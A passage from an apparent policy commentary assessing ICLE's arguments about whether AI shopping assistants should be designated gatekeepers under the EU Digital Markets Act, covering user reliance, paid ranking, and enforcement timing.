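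If an assistant's users each rely on it alone, it can have great power over a kettle maker even without any network effect among those users. The argument about network effects is therefore less reassuring for sellers than it sounds.

ICLE is more convincing about the design of the rules. Much of the DMA deals with companies that favour their own products, but an assistant with nothing of its own to sell can still steer shoppers to whichever shop pays most. Designating it as a gatekeeper would help only if regulators could enforce the act's broader duty to rank fairly. Enforcing that duty requires evidence of how the assistant chooses, and gathering it wouldn't stop anybody from trying a new product.

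ICLE also concedes that waiting too long could let new gatekeepers become entrenched. The Commission could start a market investigation into new categories at any time, but its next full review of the act isn't due until 2029. By then, some assistants will have had several more years to learn what their users buy.
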